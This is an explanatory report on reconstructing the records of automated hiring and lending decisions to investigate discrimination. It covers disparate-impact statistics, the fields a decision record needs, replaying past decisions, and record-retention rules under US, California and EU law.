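# Reconstructing Records of Automated Decisions to Investigate Discrimination

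## What a discrimination investigation needs from the records

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or that scores, ranks or filters people for a human who decides. These systems are now common in hiring, lending, insurance and public benefits. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) gives these examples: the company HireVue, which has used AI to score video interviews; US agencies that use facial recognition to detect fraud; and insurers that use detailed data on behaviour to price policies.

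When someone suspects an automated decision system of discriminating, an investigator has to work out what happened to whom. The investigator may be a regulator, an expert working for a rejected applicant, or the organisation's own auditor. All of them depend on records that are often incomplete or scattered. Reconstruction means joining the surviving records, estimating some of what is missing, and judging how far to trust the result.

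Inspecting the software is not enough to investigate discrimination. *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (Kim, 2017) points out that source code reveals little about how a program behaves in the real world, and that the cause of a biased result often lies outside the code, for instance in the past decisions that supplied the training data. Deleting race and sex from the inputs does not rule out discrimination either, because a rich dataset will probably contain other variables that track them closely. Kim defends audits that compare a system's inputs with its outputs and look for groups that systematically do worse. An auditor needs records of real decisions to do this, but does not need to see the code.

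### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic, as when a lender marks down applicants because they are women. Protected characteristics are traits on which the law forbids discrimination, such as race, sex, age and disability. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The corresponding concepts in EU and UK law are direct and indirect discrimination.

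*Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) is the standard American example of disparate impact. The employer required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disqualified black applicants and employees at a higher rate than white ones. The lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute on employment discrimination, also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel recounts this history critically in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026).

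Claims about automated systems usually rely on disparate impact because it is hard to ascribe intent to a model. Cen and colleagues note two possible exceptions. Some lawyers think a system that takes a protected characteristic as an input should face a disparate treatment analysis, and some have begun to consider the same for "reasoning" models, which write out steps that can look like a statement of intent. The most useful record for a disparate treatment claim may therefore be one person's file, with the inputs and any written reasoning intact. A disparate impact claim needs records of many people because it concerns groups.

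### The four elements, and where they are

To measure a disparate impact, an investigator must identify everyone the system assessed, the practice the organisation applied to them, the result each person received, and the group each person belonged to. The practice must be something specific, such as a test, a version of a model, or the score below which the system rejects people.

These facts are rarely stored together. At a typical employer, the recruitment team has a database of applicants. An outside supplier runs the scoring software and keeps the scores and version history on its own servers. The hiring manager's decision may be in a personnel system or an email. Answers to the voluntary questionnaire on race and sex usually go to a compliance team, which deliberately keeps them from recruiters. Each database may identify the same applicant by a different number, and possibly no one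 has ever needed to connect them.

When software comes from a supplier, investigators can face a legal obstacle as well as a technical one. Developers often protect models and data as trade secrets, and Cen and colleagues observe that this information is even harder to obtain when its owner is not a party to the lawsuit. An applicant who sues an employer over software built by another company faces this problem.

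### An example with complete records

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications in a year for one kind of job, a screening system decides who advances to an interview, and all four elements are on file.

| | Assessed | Advanced | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 600 | 180 | 30% |
| Group B | 400 | 88 | 22% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 268 | 26.8% |

The selection rate is the share of a group's members who receive the favourable result. Dividing group B's rate by group A's gives the impact ratio, which is 22 ÷ 30, or 0.73. The comparison group is usually the one with the highest rate.

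Since 1978 US agencies have had a rule of thumb for interpreting this number. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and other federal agencies adopted it in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under this four-fifths rule, enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", the Guidelines' term for such a disparity (EEOC, 1978). Four fifths of 30% is 24%, so group B's 22% is below the threshold. The group would have reached that threshold with 96 successful applicants instead of 88.

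Under the agencies' exceptions, a smaller gap may still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer's actions discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap might not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting made a group's applicant pool atypical. Investigators therefore need to calculate statistical significance as well as the ratio.

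That calculation deals with luck. Suppose that group membership made no difference and that every applicant had the same 26.8% chance. About 107 members of group B would then be expected to advance, and in fact 88 did. Some gap will appear in almost any year by chance, and the standard error measures how large such chance gaps typically are:

√(0.268 × 0.732 × (1/600 + 1/400)) ≈ 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points

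The actual gap is 8 points, about 2.8 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide, in either direction, roughly once in 200 such years. Statisticians conventionally call a result significant when it lies beyond about two standard errors, which chance produces about once in 20.

The impact ratio measures the size of the gap, while the significance test measures how strong the evidence is that the gap is not due to chance. They can lead to different conclusions. If only 100 people had applied, with 18 of 60 advancing from group A and 9 of 40 from group B, the ratio would be 0.75, below the four-fifths line, but the gap would be only 0.8 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 applicants and rates of 30% and 27%, the ratio would be 0.90, well above the line, but the gap would be more than three standard errors. The 0.73 is also only an estimate.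 Its 95% confidence interval, the range of underlying ratios reasonably compatible with these data, runs from about 0.59 to 0.92. Equal chances therefore look implausible, but the underlying ratio could still be somewhat above four fifths.

The employer's figures show a disparity that is probably not due to chance. They do not show that anyone intended it or that the software caused it. The two groups may have differed in experience or in the jobs they applied for. Even if the software caused the disparity, the employer may be able to justify the practice, for example by showing that the score predicts job performance. The figures also cannot identify which members of group B would have advanced under a different system.

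The official standing of the four-fifths rule is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because, in its view, they impose liability for unequal effects without regard to likely intent and push employers towards race-based decisions. The EEOC plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the Guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the government's regulatory agenda projected that the rescission would be final in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027, without changing how other agencies apply the Guidelines. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) pointed out that the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims. Litigants will therefore still need selection rates and significance tests. They may also need better records,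 because the opinion would require claimants to show from the first pleading that the challenged practice, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices, caused the disparity.

### Taking away one element at a time

Suppose first that the employer kept files only on people who advanced. The investigator has 180 files from group A and 88 from group B, but cannot calculate the rate at which each group advanced without knowing how many people applied. If 672 applicants had come from group A and 328 from group B, the two groups would have advanced at the same rate. The investigator can describe the people who advanced, but cannot say whether members of group B were less likely to advance.

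Losing part of the pool can be worse, because investigators can still calculate a success rate from what remains, and it may be misleading. Suppose an opening question about night shifts rejects 120 members of group B before the database creates files for them. The surviving records show 88 successes among 280 people, a rate of 31.4%, so group B now appears to do slightly better than group A. Not every file has to survive, however. When there are many applicants and an employer uses a procedure often, the EEOC's Guidelines accept a sample if it suits the applicant population and is large enough. Whether records are lost or sampled, which ones are missing must be unrelated to group and result.

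Now suppose that the pool is complete but nobody recorded which version of the system, or which settings, each applicant faced. The totals in the example fit at least two quite different histories:

| What may have happened | Group A advanced | Group B advanced |
|---|---|---|
| *The supplier replaced the model* | | |
| Old model | 90 of 300 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| New model | 90 of 300 (30%) | 28 of 200 (14%) |
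| *The employer raised the pass mark* | | |
| Low pass mark | 120 of 300 (40%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| High pass mark | 60 of 300 (20%) | 72 of 360 (20%) |

Both histories give the same yearly totals, 180 of 600 and 88 of 400. If the supplier replaced the model, the new model accounts for the whole disparity, with an impact ratio of 0.47, and the full-year ratio of 0.73 understates the problem. If the employer raised the pass mark, the same share of both groups passed under each mark, and the disparity arose because most of group B applied after the change. An investigator might still want to know why the employer raised it when it did. But without records of versions, settings and dates, the investigator cannot tell which practice, if any, produced the disparity.

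US courts have long required claimants to show which practice caused a disparity. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that nonwhite workers held most of the cannery jobs and white workers held most of the others. The Supreme Court found this insufficient and required them to isolate the specific employment practice responsible. The Office of Legal Counsel notes that Congress kept this requirement when it revised other parts of the ruling in 1991. The requirement is harder to meet when software makes the decisions, because the practice can change without any visible sign. Kim notes that if a system keeps learning, inspecting it at one time cannot explain what it did at another.

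If the results are missing, an investigator can't calculate a selection rate for either group. More often, perhaps, one result survives and another does not. Suppose the software recommended 180 members of group A and 120 of group B, 30% of each, and recruiters then interviewed all 180 but only 88 of the 120. The recommendations alone show no disparity. An investigator who has only the interview list will find one, and may well blame the software for what the recruiters did. The investigator therefore needs the final result and the result at each stage. Under the EEOC's Guidelines, the employer should examine each component if the whole selection process shows adverse impact. If it does not, the agencies will usually leave the components alone.

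Finally, without group labels, an investigator who knows that 268 of 1,000 people advanced, who they were and which practice screened them still cannot tell whether one group did worse than another. Labels for some of the people are more useful than none. The labels also have to match the complaint. The Guidelines call for records by sex and by five racial and ethnic groups, but they do not apply to age or disability discrimination, so an employer that followed them exactly might have no age labels for an investigator who suspects that the software rejects older applicants.

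### Why a gap in the records matters to both sides

The burden of proof is the duty to establish a point or lose on it. The *Title VII Statute* defines demonstrating something as meeting "the burdens of production and persuasion", which means putting forward evidence and convincing the court with it. A claimant must demonstrate that a particular practice causes a disparate impact, and the employer must then demonstrate that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. An applicant from group B who cannot obtain the files of rejected candidates cannot show the 22% rate, and the claim may fail at the outset. But if the applicant can prove the disparity from other evidence, an employer that no longer knows which model and pass mark it used will struggle to explain what it is defending, let alone show that the job required it.

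## What a decision record must contain

An employer may hold years of data about its screening system and still be unable to find out which model and pass mark it used to reject a particular applicant. Organisations mostly collect such data for reasons other than tracing individual decisions. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Seventy-four said their organisation kept records to monitor or improve the system's performance, and only 31 said it did so to comply with laws or regulations.

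### Logs, decision records, audit trails and documentation

A system log records technical events, such as the scoring service receiving a request at 14:02 and replying in 180 milliseconds. These entries help engineers find faults, but they may not include the applicant's name or the score.

A decision record holds the facts about one decision: the person, the time, the inputs, the system version and settings, the output, what any human did, and the result. An audit trail links decision records to other records chronologically. An investigator can use it to follow an application from its arrival to the rejection email and to see, for example, that someone raised the pass mark the day before the rejection. Documentation covers how the organisation bought or built the system, and includes contracts, test results and training manuals. Because it describes the intended process, it cannot establish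 what happened to a particular applicant.

Version-control software such as Git stores successive versions of code and settings, but *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it mostly serves developers. The software may not record other things an investigator may need to know, such as who approved a release and which risks they accepted.

*Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) compares a log with a decision record. Chernov's prototype applies policies to cloud computing requests and stores which policies applied, which options it rejected and why. An auditor could answer all six of Chernov's questions from these records, but only two from an ordinary log of admitted and refused requests. Because Chernov wrote the questions and none of the decisions concerned a person, the result illustrates the difference but does not measure it for hiring or lending.

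### Reviewing the whole process

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) ask what an organisation would have to record for an outsider to review its decisions. They take this idea, which they call reviewability, from English administrative law. Courts reviewing the decisions of public bodies usually examine how an official reached a decision rather than whether the outcome was right. Discrimination is one of the exceptions, so someone investigating it needs to review the process and compare outcomes.

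Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into four stages:

- **Commissioning.** The organisation defines the problem, assesses the likely impact and buys what it needs. It should record the system's purpose, the assessment and the contract, including any right to audit the supplier. They cite an Australian applicant who could not find out how software had calculated a rental subsidy because the supplier's intellectual property protected it.
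- **Model building.** Developers collect and clean data, then train and test a model. They should record their choices as well as the data: how they filled in missing values, for instance, or why they used school grades as a stand-in for success.
- **Decision-making.** The organisation runs the system. It should record inputs, outputs, versions and times, what the software displayed to staff, what staff did, and what happened to the person afterwards.
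- **Investigation.** Someone audits the system or requests information. The organisation should record what they examined, what it disclosed, and any changes it made as a result.

Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually happens at the decision-making stage, because daily practice tends to drift from written procedure. They also warn that an incomplete record can lead investigators to misplace blame, as the interview list alone did in the earlier example. But if an organisation records everything, reviewers may be unable to find what matters, and the organisation ends up holding a great deal of sensitive data.

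Most automated decisions involve more than one organisation. *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (Norval, Cobbe and Singh, 2021) extends reviewability to networks of connected devices and online services with different owners. An investigator can work out whom to question from even a coarse record, such as one showing that a company sent data to a second company's model and passed the answer to a third. But the companies may record events at different levels of detail, which somebody has to reconcile, and each knows that others could use its records against it.

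Singh, Cobbe and Norval had already proposed a technique for following data through such networks in *Decision Provenance* (2018). Provenance is the history of a piece of data: where it came from, who processed it and how, and where it went next. Decision provenance applies this to everything that leads up to a decision and everything that follows from it. An organisation usually can't track data once it passes to another company or even another software component. For example, a program that converts CVs into database entries might drop ten years of an applicant's work history. The scoring model would then score the shortened history correctly, and its own records would show no error. An investigator could find the fault only by comparing the original CV with the model's input. It is less clear how often such breaks occur. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) notes that earlier research describes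 what should be traceable but doesn't map where provenance breaks down in a large, working recommender system.

In software engineering, traceability often means being able to connect related items, such as a requirement and the component that meets it; *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes an international standard to this effect. An employer might satisfy that definition by tracing a score to version 3.2 of a model, and version 3.2 to a numbered change request. Joshua Kroll's broader account, in *Outlining Traceability* (2021), would also require knowing why someone made the request and what purpose the system served. An employer that has to justify a practice will need those reasons.

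### What record sufficiency adds

These approaches help an organisation decide what to keep, but they do not prescribe the contents of a single record. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) attempts to do so. It defines a decision record as sufficient if it is true and if someone with no other source than the record and its cited material could explain the decision, see the limits of what it established, work through it again, and challenge it. If nobody can repeat the decision, working through it again can include learning exactly why.

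Brandes derives ten questions from these uses. A reader should be able to learn what someone claimed, why the matter was open, what material the decision-maker considered, who decided, under which rule, and with what result. The reader should also learn what the result does not establish, what must remain true for it to hold, whether anyone can repeat the decision, and where to contest it. It would help a rejected job applicant, for example, to learn that a low score for one vacancy does not show that they are unsuitable for others.

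Reviewability, as Cobbe and colleagues describe it, is a method for a whole decision-making process. It leaves record formats to future guidance, and a reviewer would generally gather information from several stages. Brandes instead specifies one record that should be enough to understand the decision. Brandes wants the decision-maker to write it at the time, because a reader cannot distinguish an accurate explanation written months later from a rationalisation.

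The most useful part for investigators may be Brandes's separation of four questions about a record's quality. Software can check whether a record conforms to a format. A human reader has to judge whether its answers are specific enough to use, which Brandes calls adequacy. Checking whether its contents are true, which Brandes calls fidelity, requires evidence from outside the record. Whether the decision was right is a separate question, so a detailed and truthful record of a discriminatory rejection would still be sufficient, and would help the applicant prove the discrimination.

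Brandes tested these distinctions on invented records. Basic format validation accepted a record that left blank all 19 fields meant to answer the ten questions. Stricter checks caught the blanks but accepted a false record that reported a split vote as unanimous. Brandes also examined 25 real explanations that online platforms had filed in an EU database after restricting content or accounts. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. One platform had filled a required field with "VIDE", French for "empty". Brandes used a language model to grade the explanations and checked its grading, so another reader might get a somewhat different count.

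Brandes's own cases each concern a single object, such as an image or a label in a dataset. A discrimination inquiry needs a complete set of thousands of records that an investigator can count and compare. Brandes cites a finding by Zhao and colleagues that records written only by the party under audit cannot establish that it left nothing out. Every surviving record may be excellent even if the records of the 120 people rejected at an opening question are missing. An investigator therefore has to check the total number of records against another figure, such as the number of confirmation emails sent to applicants.

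### A minimum list of fields

The earlier example required four elements: everyone assessed, the practice applied to them, their results and their groups. An organisation needs to record at least eight fields for each decision so that an investigator can recover the first three elements and attach the fourth.

| Field | What to store | What an investigator cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Person identifier | A stable number for the person and one for each application | Count people instead of applications, or attach group labels |
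| Time | When the system produced its output and when anyone acted on it | Place the decision before or after a change, or tell whether the human saw the score first |
| Inputs as they were then | The data the model actually received | Find errors in the data, compare similar applicants, or score anyone again |
| Model version | An identifier that leads to a preserved copy | Attribute a disparity to a particular model |
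| Threshold and customer settings | The pass mark, filters and weights for that vacancy | Tell what the score meant for the applicant, or separate the employer's choices from the supplier's |
| Output | The score, rank or text as delivered | Separate the software's effect from that of the staff |
| Human action | Who did what after seeing what, including doing nothing | Tell whether a person or the software determined the result |
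| Final result | Advanced, rejected, withdrew or still open | Calculate a selection rate |

Inputs can be lost without anyone noticing, because many databases overwrite old values. An applicant who had two years' experience in March may have three by November, so an investigator who rescores the current profile would be using different inputs from the original decision. The final result also needs more than two possible values. If an employer records withdrawals as rejections and members of one group withdraw more often, perhaps because they waited longer for a reply, an investigator may attribute the resulting gap in rejection rates to the wrong step.

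The list contains no protected characteristics, but an investigator can use the identifier to connect the record to any demographic data the organisation holds elsewhere. These fields would not be enough to justify a practice. To show that a score predicts job performance, an employer needs the test results and other documentation from the earlier stages.

### A score without its threshold

Return to the employer with 1,000 applicants, and suppose that every applicant's score survives but the pass mark and the results do not. The same scores could then produce very different disparities:

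| Possible pass mark | Group A at or above it | Group B at or above it | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 330 of 600 (55%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 0.91 |
| 70 | 180 of 600 (30%) | 88 of 400 (22%) | 0.73 |
| 80 | 60 of 600 (10%) | 20 of 400 (5%) | 0.50 |

If only the scores survive, an investigator can report that one group tended to score lower than another, but cannot tell how many people this affected. If the records also show who advanced, the investigator may be able to infer the pass mark. If everyone with 70 or more advanced and nobody below 70 did, the pass mark was almost certainly 70. It is harder to infer if someone with 74 failed and someone with 66 advanced. The employer may have changed the pass mark, set different ones for different vacancies, or allowed recruiters to overrule the system. Sorting the cases by date and vacancy might show a consistent pass mark within each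 period or vacancy. If it doesn't, the investigator may be unable to tell which explanation is right.

A decision record must include the pass mark, because an individual complaint can depend on it. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes scoring each applicant twice, first with the real inputs and then with protected characteristics and close stand-ins for them replaced by the values of the advantaged group. If an applicant's score rises from 68 to 73, the change would have reversed a rejection at a pass mark of 70, but not at 75.

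Barach tried the method on a US census dataset, treating an income above $50,000 as the equivalent of advancing. An earlier measure, the share of a score that came from protected features, was worse than chance at identifying the decisions that would have changed. It scored 0.265 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the size of the change in points scored 0.963. Barach says the earlier measure failed because it ignored how close people were to the threshold. The 0.963 is less impressive than it looks, because Barach used the same rescoring to define which decisions counted as biased. It does not show that the method would find other kinds of discrimination, and Barach acknowledges that the method misses stand-ins that are not on the list of protected features.

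### A ranking and an unopened file

A recruiter receives a ranked list of 200 applicants, opens the first 25 files and invites eight people. The applicant ranked 140th gets a rejection email, although the recruiter never opened that file. The employer's procedure states that a human makes every decision, and the database shows the recruiter's name beside the rejection.

In this case, nobody overrode the software, and nobody considered the applicant beyond whatever the list displayed. The recruiter's stopping point was in effect the pass mark, although no one set it and another recruiter might have stopped at 40. An investigator can discover this only if the employer recorded the order of the list, which part of it the recruiter viewed, and which files they opened. A blank human-action field is inadequate because it could mean either that the recruiter took no action or that the software failed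 to record one.

The applicant's rank also depended on the other 199 people, so an investigator cannot reproduce it from one file and needs the whole list as it stood that day. Brandes notes that Cobbe, in earlier work on English administrative law, suggested that officials might need to be able to show that they had not simply adopted a system's output. Click records, even complete ones, are useful but inconclusive evidence on that point, because a recruiter may open a file without reading it, or reject someone fairly based on a summary in the list.

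### Replaying a past decision

An investigator can replay a decision by running the same inputs through the same system to confirm the recorded output, or by changing one thing, such as the applicant's sex, to see whether the output changes. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI systems that work through many steps. At the lower level, an auditor can recover the steps and put them in order, and at the higher level, an auditor can rerun one step with a change while holding the system's original random choices fixed everywhere else. The paper finds that existing monitoring tools mostly achieve the lower level, and that the EU's AI Act does not require the higher one.

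Both kinds of replay become difficult when a supplier retrains a model and deletes the old version. If the version labels, outputs and results survive, an investigator can still calculate selection rates for the period when the old model was in use, but cannot test what that model would have done with different inputs. Running the old applications through the new model tests only the new model, so an employer that finds no discrimination this way has not shown that the old model was fair.

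An investigator without the original model has partial substitutes. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that good records of training data and settings allow some degree of reconstruction, though retraining usually involves random choices and may not produce the same model. An investigator could also fit a simple formula to the surviving inputs and scores. Barach does this to explain which features influenced a score, but uses the real system to determine whether a decision would change. An approximation that is typically wrong by three points might describe the old model's general tendencies well enough, but it cannot settle the case of an applicant who scored 69 when the pass mark was 70.

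It may be impossible to replay a language model's output exactly, even if the organisation still has the model. These models usually choose words partly at random, so the same application can produce "limited leadership experience" in one run and "a promising leader" in the next. The organisation therefore has to store the text the model originally produced and the full instructions and documents it received. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recommends storing inputs and outputs for AI systems in general. For systems that do not always give the same answer, it also calls for storing any intermediate calculations needed to reproduce or trace a result, or justifying their absence. In some systems, saving the number that starts the random process may be enough to reproduce the output, but the organisation should test this before relying on it.

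Repeated runs can still provide evidence about the model. Suppose an investigator runs one application through the model 200 times under a man's name and 200 times under a woman's. It recommends an interview in 124 of the runs under the man's name (62%) and 96 of those under the woman's (48%). The gap is about 2.8 standard errors, so the name probably affects the model's recommendations. But the woman who applied received only one assessment, and the recommendation varies between runs under the same name, so the experiment cannot establish what she would have received under a different name. The investigator would also need the original text to know what she did receive.

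### How record-keeping changes behaviour

People behave differently when an organisation starts to record their work, often for the better. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 58 of the 100 respondents agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those called the changes positive. Twenty-two said employees had changed their behaviour. One said colleagues had become more careful when entering orders and customer details.

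Twenty-three respondents also said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One reported that people had made "mass changes to information" to meet their performance targets, then reversed them after the audit. An investigator who received only the audited version would have had no reason to doubt it.

How often employees falsify records is unknown. Chappidi and colleagues write that employees may adjust the timing of entries, classify events favourably, omit information or falsify records, but they are listing possibilities, not counting survey answers. Brandes cites the survey as though respondents had described all of these practices. The respondents came from an online recruitment platform, reported their own experience with algorithmic systems, and mostly had no more than five years of it. Their answers are good evidence that such things happen, but can't reliably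 show how often.

Staff have an incentive to embellish records, since 47 respondents said that their organisations used them to monitor or improve staff performance. In a hiring system, the human-action field is probably the most vulnerable to this. A recruiter who must give a reason for every rejection, and whose manager counts overrides, can quickly choose "insufficient experience" from a menu. Automatic records of what the recruiter opened and when are harder to embellish, though someone with access to the database could still alter them. An investigator should therefore look for a copy outside the employer's control, such as the supplier's own log, and compare the two before trusting either.

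## How long records are kept and who holds them

An investigator who wants to compare an employer's records with the supplier's log may find that the employer or the supplier has already deleted its copy. An organisation's duty to keep records depends on where it operates, what kind of decision it makes, and whether anyone has complained.

### The main retention duties

A retention period is how long an organisation must, or may, keep a record. The table uses two terms from the EU's AI Act. A provider, such as a supplier of hiring software, develops an AI system and puts it on the market. A deployer, such as an employer, uses the system in its own work.

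| Rule | Who it binds | What they must keep | For how long | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US personnel records (29 CFR 1602.14) | Employers under federal discrimination law | Any personnel or employment record they make or keep | One year from the record or the personnel action, whichever is later | In force |
| The same rule, once someone files a charge | The employer facing the charge | All personnel records relevant to it | Until the charge or lawsuit ends | In force |
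| California employment regulations | Employers with five or more employees, and their agents | Applications, personnel records, selection criteria and automated-decision system data | Four years from the record or the personnel action, whichever is later | In force since 1 October 2025 |
| US consumer credit (Regulation B) | Lenders | Applications, the information used to evaluate them, and notices of the decision | 25 months after the notice, or longer if the lender knows of an investigation or lawsuit | In force |
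| AI Act, Article 12 | Providers of high-risk systems | No records as such; the system must be able to log events | The system's lifetime | Applies to hiring and credit systems from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Providers of high-risk systems | Automatic logs under their control | At least six months | As for Article 12 |
| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Automatic logs under their control | At least six months | As for Article 12 |
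| EU and UK data protection law | Anyone responsible for personal data | Sets a maximum, not a minimum | No longer than the purpose requires | In force |

The federal employment rule, *§ 1602.14 Preservation of records made or kept* in the eCFR, dates from 1972, long before screening software. It covers application forms and "other records having to do with hiring". A score that led to a rejection easily fits that description, but a server's technical log may not. The rule also covers only records that an employer makes or keeps, so an employer that never recorded its pass mark has no record of it to preserve. Universities must keep their personnel records for two years, according to J. J. Keller, a publisher of compliance guidance.

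California's regulations set a four-year minimum for keeping employment records, "including automated-decision data", according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). The period runs from the later date, so if software scores an applicant in January and the employer rejects her in March, the four years start in March. *AI and Employee Data* (2026) explains that automated-decision system data includes data about individual applicants and data reflecting employment decisions.

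The list of records quoted in Data Protection Report's *California's anti-employment discrimination regulations now include AI, expand retention requirements* (2025) also includes selection criteria, which presumably cover a pass mark. Data Protection Report describes the change as an increase in the retention period from two years to four. However, the law firm Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) cites a California statute that requires applicants' personnel records to be kept for four years in any case. The main practical change is probably that an employer can no longer treat a screening system's data as separate from the personnel file.

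Windes' *AI in Hiring* points out that an employer in California is responsible for a discriminatory tool even if a vendor operates it. J. J. Keller notes that employers' agents, such as hiring firms, must keep the same records for four years. A company that only sells scoring software may not count as an agent, so an employer cannot assume that the company will keep its copy that long.

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to keep the recorded information they used to evaluate an application, generally for 25 months. This would normally include a credit model's score. The regulation does not mention model versions or thresholds, so a lender might keep every score for the full period and still be unable to explain what a score meant.

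### The AI Act's new dates

The AI Act's logging duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for a group of high-risk uses that includes employment and credit assessment, as the National Law Review confirms, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The amendment did not change the wording of the three logging articles.

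The delay occurred partly because the technical standards were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, last updated October 2026), only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

Many existing systems will be exempt from the duties even after December 2027. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before that date, the Act will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model of system, so the provider can keep selling an unchanged product to new customers. An employer could use a screening system from 2026 well into the 2030s without any duty under the Act to keep its logs. It is less clear whether retraining the model on new data would count as a significant change in design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030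 in any case.

For systems within its scope, the Act requires less detail than an investigator would want. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events that help people identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. It lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. Article 12 has no such list for hiring or credit, so a log might comply without containing the pass mark or showing which files a recruiter opened.

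Providers and deployers must keep logs only if the logs are under their control. An employer that uses software on a supplier's servers may control none of the logs, in which case only the supplier has to keep them. The European Commission's *Article 26* and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* both give six months as the minimum and require a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. Six months may be too short for a hiring system if rejected applicants have longer than that to complain. Financial institutions must keep the logs as part of their documentation under financial services law.

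By contrast, Article 18 of the Act requires providers to keep documentation for ten years, as Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, points out. In 2035 an investigator may be able to read how a provider designed and tested a model, but have no record of anyone the model assessed.

### Retention periods and complaint deadlines

A retention period helps a complainant only if it outlasts the deadline for complaining. Under Title VII, a rejected applicant normally has 180 days to file a charge, which is a formal complaint to the EEOC, or 300 days where a state or local agency enforces a similar law. The federal one-year retention period is at least 65 days longer than these deadlines. California requires records to be kept for four years and gives people three years to complain to the Civil Rights Department.

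Someone who suspects a lender of discrimination has five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but the lender can usually delete the file after 25 months. That leaves almost three years in which a borrower can still sue but the lender may have lawfully destroyed the evidence.

EU countries set their own deadlines for discrimination claims, so the AI Act's six-month retention period will be long enough in some and too short in others. Britain has no general fixed retention period for recruitment records. Employment tribunals there have traditionally required claims within three months, and the Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for six. An employer that deletes its files on the last day for claims may still be deleting them too early, because it may not hear of a claim until some time after the applicant makes it.

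### The duty to delete

EU and UK data protection law also limits how long organisations may keep personal data. Under the storage-limitation principle in Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), they may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as their purpose requires. The data-minimisation principle limits them to the data they need for that purpose. Data protection law takes precedence over the AI Act's logging articles where the two conflict.

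These principles allow an employer to keep evidence it may soon need. The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, and its right to erasure does not apply where an organisation needs the data to establish or defend a legal claim. An employer can therefore justify keeping applicants' records until the deadline for complaints has passed, plus some extra time in case notice of a complaint arrives late. Keeping every video interview for ten years in case it proves useful would be harder to justify.

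An employer may instead remove names and other identifiers and keep the rest. This protects applicants' privacy and preserves the distribution of scores, but if the employer also destroys the key linking each score to a person, an investigator can no longer match the scores to results or group labels. An employer can reduce this problem by replacing names with stable codes and keeping the key separately until the deadline passes. The coded records are still personal data, so the storage limit still applies.

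### A complaint on day 290

Suppose a multinational employer bases its deletion schedule on the AI Act's minimum and deletes its detailed logs after six months everywhere, but keeps applicants' files and final results for a year. It rejects an applicant in a US state other than California where the 300-day limit applies.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The system gives the applicant 68 against a pass mark of 70, and the employer sends a rejection |
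| 60 | The supplier replaces the model |
| 183 | The employer's deletion program removes the detailed logs for day 0 |
| 290 | The applicant files a charge with the EEOC, and the employer's duty to keep relevant records now lasts until the case ends |
| 300 | The time limit for a charge expires; the EEOC, which has ten days to notify the employer, must have done so by now |
| 365 | The ordinary one-year period for applicants' files would have ended |

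The applicant has met the deadline, but much of the decision record no longer exists:

| Field | What survives on day 290 |
|---|---|
| Person identifier | The employer's number for the applicant, though perhaps not the supplier's |
| Time | The date of the rejection, but not the time of the score |
| Inputs as they were then | The original CV, but not the data the model received from it |
| Model version | Nothing in the logs; the supplier's release notes may show which version was in use |
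| Threshold and customer settings | Nothing, unless someone mentioned the pass mark in an email or a report |
| Output | Nothing, unless the employer copied the score into its applicant database |
| Human action | The name beside the rejection, but not what that person viewed |
| Final result | The rejection |

If the other candidates' files also survive, and another source identifies each candidate's group, an investigator can calculate how often each group advanced. But US law requires showing which practice caused any disparity, and the investigator will struggle to do that.

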